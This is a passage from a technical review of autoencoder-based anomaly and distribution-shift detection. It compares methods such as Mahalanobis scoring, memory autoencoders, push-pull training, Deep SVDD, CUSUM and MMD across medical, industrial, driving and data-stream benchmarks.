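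Other medical studies also report that subtle abnormalities are hard to detect. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Paranasal Anomalies in the Maxillary Sinus* (2022) reports that an autoencoder did worst on thickening of the sinus lining, which can look almost healthy, and better on polyps and cysts, which form visible masses. Squared error worked better than absolute error as the score because squaring gives more weight to large errors in a small area. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) also notes that subtle changes in brightness will produce only small pixel errors.

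*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of such work, concludes that reconstruction error may be suitable for detecting large tumours with strong contrast. It adds that a detector can be noticeably weakened if just 3% of its training scans are abnormal.

### Industrial defects under changing light

Meissen and colleagues worked with greyscale scans and suspected that the problem is less severe in color images, since similar methods had done well at finding defects in manufactured goods. Results on a newer benchmark, MVTec AD 2, are less encouraging. It has eight kinds of scene, with small defects, transparent or overlapping objects, and at least four lighting conditions for each. According to *SuperAD* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition on this benchmark, mainstream methods score below 30% on the hardest scenes,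 which show cans and grains of rice.

MSFlow, a detector that fits normalizing flows to pretrained features, lost 51.1% of its AU-PRO score when the test images mixed several kinds of lighting. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect a detector marks while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the normal pixels. It gives every defect equal weight regardless of size, so it doesn't show how often a detector misses small ones.

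A factory detector should flag a scratch on a product but ignore a change in lighting, which is usually harmless. A driving monitor may need to react to that kind of lighting change. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle shifts will also make it raise more alarms about harmless ones.

### Predicting failures in a driving simulator

A driving monitor can miss some changes in the weather and still be useful if it warns before the car gets into trouble. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether reconstruction error can give that warning. They used neural networks that had learned to keep a simulated car in its lane by imitating a human driver. Their monitor, SelfOracle, used autoencoders trained on camera images from normal driving. Some versions reconstructed the current frame, and others predicted it from the frames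 just before.

The threshold comes from a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, fitted to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. The user picks an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 0.01%, and reads the threshold off the curve. This avoids recording millions of normal frames, but the threshold is accurate only if the curve fits the most extreme errors. The choice of a gamma distribution treats the error in each pixel as Gaussian, which is an approximation.

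They then added rain, snow or darkness during the drive, none of which the steering networks had seen in training. Over 72 simulations, the monitor predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It did much better than DeepRoad, an existing method for checking a driving network's inputs.

This is a good result, but predicting crashes is easier than detecting shifts. Failing to flag drizzle that doesn't affect the steering doesn't count as a miss, and the conditions that do cause crashes tend to be far from the normal data. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, the reconstruction error was low in sunshine. It rose moderately in milder bad weather but stayed below the threshold, although the car had already stopped following the centre of its lane. It crossed the threshold only in heavy rain at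 night, when the car drove off the road.

Fog could be harder for this kind of monitor to detect than rain, because rain adds detail to an image and fog removes it. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel's original value, with weight t, with a uniform grey, with weight 1 − t. Suppose a linear autoencoder reconstructs plain grey perfectly. Fog then multiplies its error at every pixel by t, and its squared error by t². A light haze with t = 0.8 would cut the squared error by 36%, so the detector would rate the hazy street as more normal than the clear one. A detector that flags only high errors can't catch a shift that lowers them, though the effect of fog will vary because real fog thickens with distance and practical autoencoders are not linear.

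Keser and colleagues cite a later comparison, from 2021, in which Hell, Hinz and colleagues found that two methods detected shifts in driving conditions better than variational autoencoders. One was likelihood regret, which measures how much better a variational autoencoder could fit an input if it were tuned to that input alone. The other learned its features by solving artificial tasks on unlabelled images.

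## Changes to training and features that expose more shifts

The simplest change is to keep the autoencoder and add a second score for how unusual an input's bottleneck value is, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. For example, if a linear autoencoder is trained on readings from two thermometers in one tank, its reconstruction error can't reveal that both read 50 degrees too high, even though the bottleneck value is then about seven standard deviations from its usual value.

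### Scoring position in the bottleneck

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add that missing distance to the score. If the bottleneck values z of the normal data have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations z is from the mean, allowing for correlations. The anomaly score is the sum of this distance and the reconstruction error, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out normal images so that neither dominates.

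They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit at ten bottleneck widths and used the other nine digits as OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC for two of the normal digits.

| Bottleneck | Normal digit 0: error only | Normal digit 0: combined | Normal digit 2: error only | Normal digit 2: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
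| 16 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.972 | 0.715 | 0.871 |
| 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

As the bottleneck widens from 8 to 64, the combined score hardly changes, while reconstruction error alone gets much worse. This is useful because users can't tell from normal data that a bottleneck is too wide. At 512 the combined score fails too, presumably because about 5,000 training images are too few to estimate such a large covariance matrix well.

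At the width where reconstruction error did best, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits, but for the digit 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. Denouden and colleagues report a false positive rate without saying which class is positive. The values make sense if OOD digits are the positives, in which case the rate is the share of normal digits flagged when 5% of OOD digits are missed. On that reading, with 2 as the normal digit and a width of 16, reconstruction error alone flagged every normal 2, and the combined score flagged 26%.

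The Mahalanobis distance treats the normal data as a single Gaussian. With two normal valve positions, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so a valve jammed halfway has zero distance as well as zero reconstruction error. A Gaussian mixture can put a separate Gaussian at each position. In DAGMM, Zong and colleagues (2018) fit a mixture to the bottleneck values and the reconstruction error together, and flag inputs where the density is low.

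DAGMM's results vary widely. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an F1 of 0.937 for DAGMM and 0.934 for a plain autoencoder on computer-network records. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained detectors on nine of the ten digits and tested them on the tenth. DAGMM's average AUROC was 0.423, worse than guessing, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder.

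Bouman and Heskes object that anomalies can also lie close to normal data in the bottleneck. Their blend of a 0 and a 1 came from a point where the two classes meet. A score based on position in the bottleneck could have caught their other blind spot, which was away from the training digits. But a score of this kind missed nearly all the hidden faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. That score, T², is the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

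### Restricting what the network can rebuild

Gong and colleagues let the decoder use only stored examples of normal codes. Their network has a memory of N items m₁, …, m_N, each the same size as the bottleneck, and learns these items along with its other weights. It compares an input's code z with every item and gives each a weight

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and mᵢ. The decoder then receives the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ in place of z. Such an average can't lie outside the stored items, so the network can no longer reconstruct (100, 100) just because it lies on the same line as the normal data.

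Cosine similarity runs only from −1 to 1, so with 100 items, none can have more than about 7% of the total weight. The weights alone would therefore blend many items, and such a blend may reproduce an anomaly. To limit this, the network sets every weight below a cutoff to zero and rescales the rest. The cutoff is between 1/N and 3/N, where N is the number of items. Training also includes a small penalty for spreading the weight over many items. Even so, an average of just two items could reproduce the valve jammed halfway.

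When each class in turn was treated as normal, the memory raised average AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR10. On three surveillance video datasets, the gains were between 0.015 and 0.024. The memory added about 0.4 milliseconds to the roughly 26 milliseconds needed to process each video frame. A larger drawback is that the network may also reconstruct normal inputs less well if they differ from the stored items, as both Yoon and colleagues and Bouman and Heskes point out.

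Normalized autoencoders instead penalize low reconstruction error outside the normal data. Yoon and colleagues turn the error into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a scale and Ω is the integral of exp(−error(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Training maximizes the density of the normal data, which means minimizing their average error divided by T, plus ln Ω. Low error anywhere else increases Ω and so raises the loss. An autoencoder that perfectly reconstructed an endless line would make Ω infinite, so this kind of training rules it out.

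Computing Ω directly is infeasible for images, so each training step draws samples from the network's own density, which is high where reconstruction error is low. The step then raises the error on those samples and lowers it on normal data. The two changes cancel if the sample density matches the training density.

To draw a sample, the method repeatedly moves a point towards lower error, adding some random noise each time. A short search from a training image stays near the normal data and never finds a distant blind spot, so Yoon and colleagues first search the bottleneck for codes whose decoded images have low error, and start from those images. Bouman and Heskes recommend much the same search for checking a finished autoencoder, but Yoon and colleagues use it during training to remove the blind spots it finds.

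In the test with one digit left out, the normalized autoencoder averaged an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder. When the samples started from training images, the average was only 0.679, so nearly all the improvement depended on the better starting points. The largest gain was on the digit 1, where AUROC rose from 0.131 to 0.919.

Yoon and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.175 to 0.920 with CIFAR10 photographs as normal data and house numbers as OOD inputs. Yong and Brintrup's plain autoencoder scored 0.686 on the same pair of data sets, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Yoon and colleagues also tuned the settings on a further set of OOD images, which a user with only normal data would not have.

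The method adds a sampling run to every training step. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the network also first had to be trained as an ordinary autoencoder to give decent results. The method targets inputs that the normal distribution could never produce, so it doesn't address shifts that overlap with normal data.

### Training against altered copies

Another way to raise the error outside the normal data is to create unfamiliar inputs by altering normal ones. Denoising autoencoders learn to undo such alterations. Push-pull training adds a penalty when the network's output stays close to the altered copy. Yamaç and colleagues introduced it in September 2026 to keep the learned range from growing too wide.

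Let x be a normal input, x̃ its altered copy, r the network's reconstruction of x̃, and d the distance between two inputs. The push-pull loss is

d(r, x) + max(0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(r, x̃)).

The pull term, d(r, x), pulls the reconstruction towards the original. The push term is positive whenever the distance between the reconstruction and the altered copy is less than α times the size of the alteration. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary reconstruction error on unaltered inputs. It can also include a penalty that keeps the bottleneck values sparse.

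For example, in the plant that runs pump A or pump B but never both, the normal reading (4, 0, 0) can be altered to (4, 3, 0). With α = 1, a network that copies the altered reading has pull and push terms of 3 each, while one that restores (4, 0, 0) has a loss of zero. Setting α to 0 removes the push term and leaves a denoising autoencoder. With α = 2, restoring the original and overshooting to (4, −1, 0) both give a loss of 3, so with α this large, the loss no longer favors the exact original.

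If the push term is small for an altered copy, the copy's reconstruction error is guaranteed to be at least about α times the size of the alteration. This guarantee covers only the alterations sampled in training and, at most, inputs near them. If training simulated only leaks, the network could still perfectly reconstruct a reading with both pumps running. The guaranteed minimum error also shrinks with the size of the alteration, so it is weakest for subtle shifts.

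Yamaç and colleagues tested the loss on the digits 4, 5 and 7, using the wider bottleneck of nine numbers. In some versions, they then froze the trained autoencoder and trained a second one on its bottleneck values, first expanding the nine numbers to 60.

| Training with a nine-number bottleneck | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Denoising | 0.895 | 0.895 |
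| Push-pull | 0.897 | 0.909 |
| Push-pull with sparsity | 0.903 | 0.928 |

A second stage without the push term adds nothing, because it can copy the codes it receives. Also hiding parts of the training images raised the best result only to 0.929. On the harder set of normal digits (0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9), push-pull training and a second stage together raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.816, but adding sparsity reduced it to 0.782. A user with only normal data could not know whether sparsity would help.

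A further analysis of which digits benefited flags an image if its reconstruction error or the change the second stage makes to its code is unusually large, with thresholds set for a combined false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Unfamiliar digit | Flagged by image error | Flagged by change in code | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 33% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 97% | 44% | 2% |
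| 3 | 83% | 13% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 8 | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 87% |

The second stage detects many of the 1s, which image error misses. It hardly helps with the 9s, which can look a lot like a 4 or a 7. Yamaç and colleagues attribute the missed 9s to the pixel distance they use, which places them close to the normal digits.

Push-pull training can also make a position score less useful. In all 16 configurations tested, the second stage moved the codes of unfamiliar digits closer to the nearest normal class, by 2% to 21% at the median. Adding a Mahalanobis distance might therefore help less with second-stage codes than it did for Denouden and colleagues.

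### Degraded photographs

A test on photographs comes closer to the covariate shifts found in camera images. Yamaç and colleagues trained on 8,693 clean images and on copies altered with a combination of blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression. They tested on 16 kinds of degraded photographs, including rain and underwater scenes, which the alterations didn't imitate. Average AUROC rose from 0.504 for the plain autoencoder to 0.929 with push-pull training and 0.941 with a second stage.

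One of the test sets shows the same 200 video frames at five levels of motion blur, with the sharp frames as the normal inputs. The results depend strongly on how subtle the blur is:

| Blur level | Plain autoencoder | Push-pull | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.727 | 0.608 | 0.600 |
| 0.4 | 0.658 | 0.760 | 0.781 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.921 | 0.955 |
| 0.8 | 0.770 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
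| 1.0 | 0.572 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

At the mildest blur level, push-pull training did worse than leaving the autoencoder unchanged. This may be because it also raised the squared error on sharp frames to about 90 times that of the plain autoencoder, which could easily hide the extra error from faint blur.

The average gain would also look smaller against a stronger baseline, because the plain autoencoder's bottleneck held three quarters as many numbers as the image and so could copy almost anything. The scores depend on the choice of clean images too. For one set of blurred frames, push-pull training had an AUROC of 0.947 when the clean images were sharp versions of the same frames, but 0.998 when they were crops from very high-resolution photographs. The rain and underwater tests used only such crops as clean images, so differences in content and sharpness probably made those tests easier.

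The experiment also shows that a shift can lower reconstruction error, as it did in the simple model of fog. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder taken from an image generator, without retraining it. At the strongest blur, its squared error was about a ninth of its error on the sharp frames. Its AUROC was 0.035, which means that a blurred frame almost always scored as more normal than a sharp one.

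### Learning features for the boundary

One-class SVMs and SVDD use a kernel that is fixed in advance and may respond to the wrong features. One solution is to train an autoencoder and fit a one-class SVM to its bottleneck values. The kernel then adds up fewer coordinates, which reduces dilution. But training for reconstruction can discard information needed to detect a shift. In the tank example, the one-number code omits the difference between the thermometers, so no boundary around the codes can detect that their readings have drifted apart.

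This combination did badly in Keser and colleagues' tests on street scenes. It also did badly by PR-AUC in Hartung and colleagues' comparison on Tennessee Eastman data.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train the features and the boundary together. Their method, Deep SVDD, replaces SVDD's kernel with a neural network φ and minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ (squared weights).

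Here c is a fixed centre rather than a kernel width, and λ controls a penalty on large weights. The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². A second version also learns a radius and, like the one-class SVM, has a parameter ν that limits the share of training inputs outside that radius. Deep SVDD's training time grows linearly with the number of training inputs, while that of kernel methods grows at least quadratically unless they use approximations. Deep SVDD also has no support vectors to store.

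Training can fail because the network can make every distance zero by giving the same output for every input. If c is free to move, this happens when all the weights are zero and c equals the resulting output. Ruff and colleagues therefore run some training data through the untrained network and fix c at the mean output, making sure it differs from the output with zero weights. They also remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, because a network with zero weights could otherwise use them to output c every time. Bounded activations such as the sigmoid are risky too, since a unit stuck near its limit acts as a constant.

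Ordinary SVDD avoids this collapse only because its kernel is fixed. Choosing the kernel width to minimize the size of the ball would lead to an infinitely wide kernel, which maps every input to the same point.

Preventing a constant output doesn't ensure that the features respond to the shifts a detector should catch. Suppose two thermometers both average 20 degrees, and a linear Deep SVDD network without bias terms is trained on their readings. The network needs the shared temperature's nonzero mean to reach c, the fixed point it is trained to map normal inputs to. The difference between the thermometers averages zero, so any weight on it only spreads the outputs, and the best weight is zero. If one thermometer then reads 5 degrees too high and the other 5 too low, the score doesn't change. Deep networks are not linear, but the loss is still lower when they ignore whatever varies among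 normal inputs without helping them reach c.

*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows that the normal data can fill only part of the learned sphere, leaving a large empty space where the detector would accept unfamiliar inputs. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adds a noise-based penalty against collapse, which allows bias terms and bounded activations again. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing collapse a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a deficiency of Deep SVDD, along with its rough estimates of the centre and radius.

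### How the methods compare in 2026

Yamaç and colleagues' benchmarks include most of these methods. On MNIST and CIFAR10, they treat each class in turn as normal and the others as OOD, and the table gives the average AUROC. For Arrhythmia, a set of 452 heart records, the measure is F1.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | not reported | 0.452 |
| DAGMM | not reported | 0.544 | 0.498 |
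| Memory autoencoder | 0.952 | 0.585 | 0.511 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.348 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.947 | 0.690 | 0.608 |
| Push-pull | 0.994 | 0.713 | 0.677 |
| Push-pull, two stages | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.708 |

The plain autoencoder beats all the older methods on CIFAR10 and Arrhythmia. The plain autoencoder that Gong and colleagues tested scored only 0.571 on CIFAR10, so differences in architecture, data preparation and training can matter more than adding a memory. Only the last three rows definitely share an architecture and training budget.

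Push-pull training has the best results in the table, but Yamaç and colleagues used validation data containing anomalies to choose α and decide which stage of training to keep. On MNIST, about four fifths of the push-pull gain came from the pull term alone. The Arrhythmia scores are all consistent with a test set of 13 anomalous records. If the test set was that size, the two-stage version found on average 1.3 more anomalies than the plain autoencoder. On CIFAR100, which has a wider range of objects, the two-stage version scored 0.689, while a network trained to restore altered images scored 0.788.

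The comparison leaves out normalized autoencoders and the Mahalanobis score. Bouman and Heskes (2025) single out normalization as a way to limit how well autoencoders reconstruct inputs outside the normal data, and particle physicists were still developing the method in 2025.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in the bottleneck | Low error far from the normal codes | Better on 8 of 10 digits for Denouden and colleagues | Little computation; assumes one Gaussian cloud |
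| Density model in the bottleneck (DAGMM) | Gaps between groups of normal codes | Slight gain on network records; 0.423 on left-out digits | Misses anomalies whose codes look normal |
| Memory of normal codes | Reconstruction outside the normal range | 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR10 for Gong and colleagues | Can reconstruct normal inputs less well |
| Normalized autoencoder | Low error anywhere outside the normal data | 0.677 to 0.955 on left-out digits for Yoon and colleagues | Sampling at every training step |
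| Push-pull training | A learned range that is too wide | 0.504 to 0.929 on degraded photographs for Yamaç and colleagues | Guarantee covers only sampled alterations; worse on the mildest blur |
| One-class SVM on autoencoder codes | Too many coordinates for the kernel | At least 74% of obstacles missed in Keser and colleagues' tests | Codes may omit the shift |
| Deep SVDD | Features not learned for the boundary | 0.648 on CIFAR10, below a plain autoencoder | Can collapse; may ignore informative differences |

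## Testing many inputs together to detect a shift no single input reveals

Better training and features can't help a detector classify an input that could equally well be normal. But many shifts persist, such as those caused by a worn sensor or by fog, which can last for hours, so a monitor can base its alarm on the combined scores of many inputs.

### How many inputs it takes

If the scores of normal inputs have standard deviation σ, the mean of n independent scores has standard deviation σ/√n. A constant shift raises the mean by the same amount for any n, so the shift becomes easier to detect as n grows.

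In the earlier example, a fault that moved one of 100 residuals by 2 standard deviations raised the average score by only 0.28 standard deviations. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold for the mean of n scores is 2.33/√n standard deviations above normal. To catch the fault 90% of the time, the faulty mean must lie a further 1.28/√n above that threshold:

0.283 = (2.33 + 1.28)/√n, so n ≈ 160.

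| Independent inputs averaged | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 163 | 90% |

A rise half as large would need four times as many inputs, or about 650.

Averaging also reduces false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the camera monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour when it tests single frames but about two when it tests windows of 163 frames. Windows of only about 280 independent frames would reduce that to one a day and still catch the fault 90% of the time.

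These figures apply when the normal mean is known exactly. *Online Boosting Adaptive Learning under Concept Drift for Multistream Classification* (2023) describes a monitor that estimates it from a reference window of the same length as the recent one, with a margin of 3σ/√n. Because the two means are equally noisy, each window must contain about twice as many inputs to give the same detection rate.

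### Correlated inputs

Frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so their scores are far from independent. Suppose neighboring scores have correlation r, and the correlation falls to r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on. A long window of n scores then carries only as much information about the mean as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent scores.

| Correlation r | Inputs needed | At ten frames a second | At one reading every three minutes |
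|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 16 seconds | 8 hours |
| 0.5 | 490 | 49 seconds | 1 day |
| 0.9 | 3,100 | 5 minutes | 6.5 days |
| 0.99 | 32,000 | 54 minutes | 68 days |

At r = 0.9, a user who ignored the correlation and used the threshold for independent scores would have a false alarm rate of nearly 30% instead of 1% on windows of 163 inputs.

An influence shared by every input in the window is worse still. If all the frames from one drive have the same camera angle and road surface, the scores of any two frames might have a correlation of 0.02, however far apart the frames are. Averaging doesn't remove this shared variation, so with a threshold that allows for it, even an infinitely long window would detect the fault only 37% of the time.

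### Tracking the share of rejected inputs

The simplest monitor to build on a one-class SVM counts its rejections. The user trains the detector on normal data and measures how often it rejects held-out normal inputs, since that rate is usually somewhat higher than ν. The monitor then raises an alarm when a new batch has more rejections than chance would explain. If the detector rejects 5% of normal inputs, a batch of 200 should contain about 10 rejections, and setting the alarm at 18 or more gives a false alarm on about 1% of normal batches.

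Counting flagged inputs discards information about how far each input lies from the boundary. In the running example, the detector flags 1% of normal inputs and 2.2% of faulty ones, and telling those rates apart reliably would take well over a thousand inputs. With a boundary that flagged half of the normal inputs, about 270 would be enough. A setting such as ν = 0.5 can therefore suit a monitor that counts flagged inputs, even though it is unsuitable for judging inputs one at a time.

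The One-Class Drift Detector, described in *SUDS* (2024), signals drift when the number of outliers in a window reaches a threshold. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used rejections to decide when to retrain malware classifiers. They believed they were the first to detect drift with a one-class SVM, although the One-Class Drift Detector came earlier.

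They sorted 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware by date and divided each family into batches of 50. A one-class SVM trained on one batch gives a starting ratio of rejected to accepted samples. If a later batch's ratio differs from this ratio by more than a set amount, the system retrains both the one-class SVM and the classifier that distinguishes between two families. The table gives results averaged over 20 pairs of families, with a small neural network as the classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test explained below.

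| When the classifier is retrained | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| When the one-class SVM signals drift | 94.9% | over 65% |
| When a clustering method signals drift | 94.8% | over 58% |
| When MMD signals drift | 93.8% | over 69% |
| At every batch | 96.7% | none |

Retraining clearly helps, but how much the drift detector contributes is less clear. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose ν and the alarm threshold after seeing which values gave good combinations of accuracy and savings. They also didn't test retraining at every third batch, which would save about as much work without a detector. Because the starting ratio comes from the samples the one-class SVM trained on, a new batch will tend to have more rejections even if nothing has changed. With 50 training samples and 470 features, that effect could be large.

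### Cumulative sums

A monitor with fixed windows loses time when a shift begins partway through one, and the user has to choose the window's length in advance. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids both problems. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) gives it in this form:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k).

Here e_t is the score of input t, v is the normal mean score, and k is a small allowance called the slack. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum g_t exceeds a threshold H. With v = 0 and k = 0.5, the scores 1.2, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.4 give sums of 0.7, 0, 0.4 and 1.3. On normal data the slack keeps returning the sum to zero, but if the mean score rises by more than k and stays there, the sum climbs until it passes H.

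Users typically set k to half the shift they want to detect. For a rise of 0.28 standard deviations, k = 0.14 and H = 22 give about one false alarm per 17,000 inputs and an average delay of about 140 inputs, if the scores are independent and roughly Gaussian. Testing windows of 163 inputs gives a similar false alarm rate, but can't raise an alarm until the window is full. Fog and blur can lower reconstruction error, so it is also worth running a second sum that tracks decreases in the score.

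*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) applies a cumulative sum test to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on network traffic. In 1,000 simulated episodes of up to 200 steps, the test missed no changes, raised an alarm too early in 1.2% of episodes, and took 18.5 steps on average to detect the change.

The hard faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant take much longer to detect. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever (2010) used their knowledge of the plant to pick one measurement for each fault. For fault 3 they summed deviations in the flow of cooling water to the reactor, which the controller adjusts to keep the temperature steady. Because faults 9 and 15 change the variability of a measurement more than its mean, for these they summed a value based on √|z|, where z is the measurement's standardized deviation.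 If z is standard Gaussian, √|z| is roughly Gaussian with mean 0.822 and standard deviation 0.349, and its mean rises when z becomes more variable. They also combined the three sums into one statistic for an operator who doesn't know which fault to expect.

| Fault | Average delay, sum chosen for that fault | Average delay, combined statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (feed temperature, step) | 127 hours | 102 hours |
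| 9 (feed temperature, random) | 8 hours | 276 hours |
| 15 (sticking valve) | 41 hours | 90 hours |

The usual test run ends 40 hours after the fault begins, so on average the alarms for faults 3 and 15 would come after the run had ended. Detection also depended heavily on knowing which measurements to monitor. When Bin Shams and colleagues tried a multivariate cumulative sum over all the measurements, it detected none of the three faults.

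Du and Du (2018), in *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM*, first filtered noise out of the measurements. They report delays of 3.9, 32.7 and 30.3 hours, compared with 114.8, 142.2 and 65.3 hours for the earlier technique. However, they assumed that measurement noise was small and used the known effects of each fault to choose which variable to watch.

In *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) also conclude that cumulative sums reveal these faults only after a relatively long time. They instead add a random test signal to the plant's inputs, which makes the faults easier to tell apart, but their network needs labelled examples of each fault.

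### Comparing a recent window with normal data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could come from the same distribution. MMD is the distance between the two sets' mean feature vectors in a kernel's feature space, and its square depends only on similarities:

MMD² = (mean similarity within the normal sample) + (mean similarity within the recent window) − 2 × (mean similarity between the two).

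To decide whether to raise an alarm, the monitor pools the two sets, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the original MMD² is larger than, say, 99% of the shuffled values. The shuffling treats the inputs as independent, so correlated frames will cause false alarms here too.

MMD can detect some shifts that leave the average score unchanged. In the plant that runs pump A half the time and pump B the other half, suppose two readings have similarity 1 if they come from the same pump and 0 otherwise. Normal readings then have a mean similarity of 0.5 to each other. If pump A breaks down, every reading in the window comes from pump B. These readings still have a mean similarity of 0.5 to the normal data, so a detector that scores by that similarity misses the shift. But their mean similarity to each other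 is now 1, which raises MMD² from 0 to 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of such tests on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs. The researchers shifted the test images in various ways, reduced each image to a few numbers, and compared samples of 10 to 10,000 test images with normal ones at a false alarm rate of 5%. Their best method used the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. For each class, it measured the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of that probability (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test), with a stricter threshold to allow for running several tests. The table gives the share of shifts it detected.

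| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| 10% of images altered | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| All images altered | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues treat a 50% detection rate as chance, but a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect 5% of shifts by chance. Even by the 5% standard, the test barely detected the faintest pixel noise. It did so 3% of the time with 100 images and 10% with 10,000, presumably because the noise hardly changed the classifier's outputs.

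They also tried MMD on the 32 bottleneck values of an autoencoder. With 1,000 images, it detected 59% of shifts when the autoencoder was trained and 61% when it was untrained, so learning to reconstruct normal images gave no advantage. They didn't test reconstruction error.

### Autoencoder errors in data streams

In *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, Komorniczak (2026) uses reconstruction error to detect drift in a data stream. Her method trains an autoencoder on the first chunk of the stream and stores up to 1,000 reconstruction errors as a reference. For each later chunk of 200 inputs, it draws 30 errors from the chunk and 30 from the reference, then uses a t-test to check whether the chunk's mean error is higher. It does this 15 times and signals drift if more than 30% of the tests are significant at the 5% level. It then retrains the autoencoder on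 the current chunk if it has signaled drift.

She compared it with six other detectors, including the One-Class Drift Detector, on 1,800 synthetic streams with 50 features each, in which known classes shifted and new ones appeared. The autoencoder ranked first, second and third on three measures of how well alarms matched the real changes, although another method was statistically tied for first. In streams with three new classes that were easy to separate, the nearest alarm was on average 3.5 chunks from each real change for the autoencoder and 14.4 for the One-Class Drift Detector. When the classes overlapped more, the distances grew to 12.1 and 26.7 chunks. New classes were also harder to detect when they made up a smaller share of the inputs.

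The small samples make the method less sensitive than it could be. For a rise of 0.28 standard deviations, a t-test on 30 errors from each side is significant only about 29% of the time, just short of the required 30%. A single test with all 200 errors and the full reference would detect the rise about 98% of the time. The tests also detect only increases in error. All the drifts in the experiment were sudden, and Komorniczak tuned every method's settings on the streams beforehand, so the results are limited evidence of how well the method would detect slow wear in a real sensor.

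Retraining after an alarm is appropriate when the stream's normal content has changed. But if a fault caused the alarm, the retrained autoencoder learns to reconstruct faulty inputs and stops detecting them.

### Windows compared with single images

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested both approaches on aerial photographs. A classifier trained on one collection dropped from 98% to 84% accuracy on another collection with the same kinds of scene. Six methods that judged single images had AUROCs between 0.713 and 0.773 and FPR95 between 83% and 88%, so by the usual definition they missed more than four in five shifted images.

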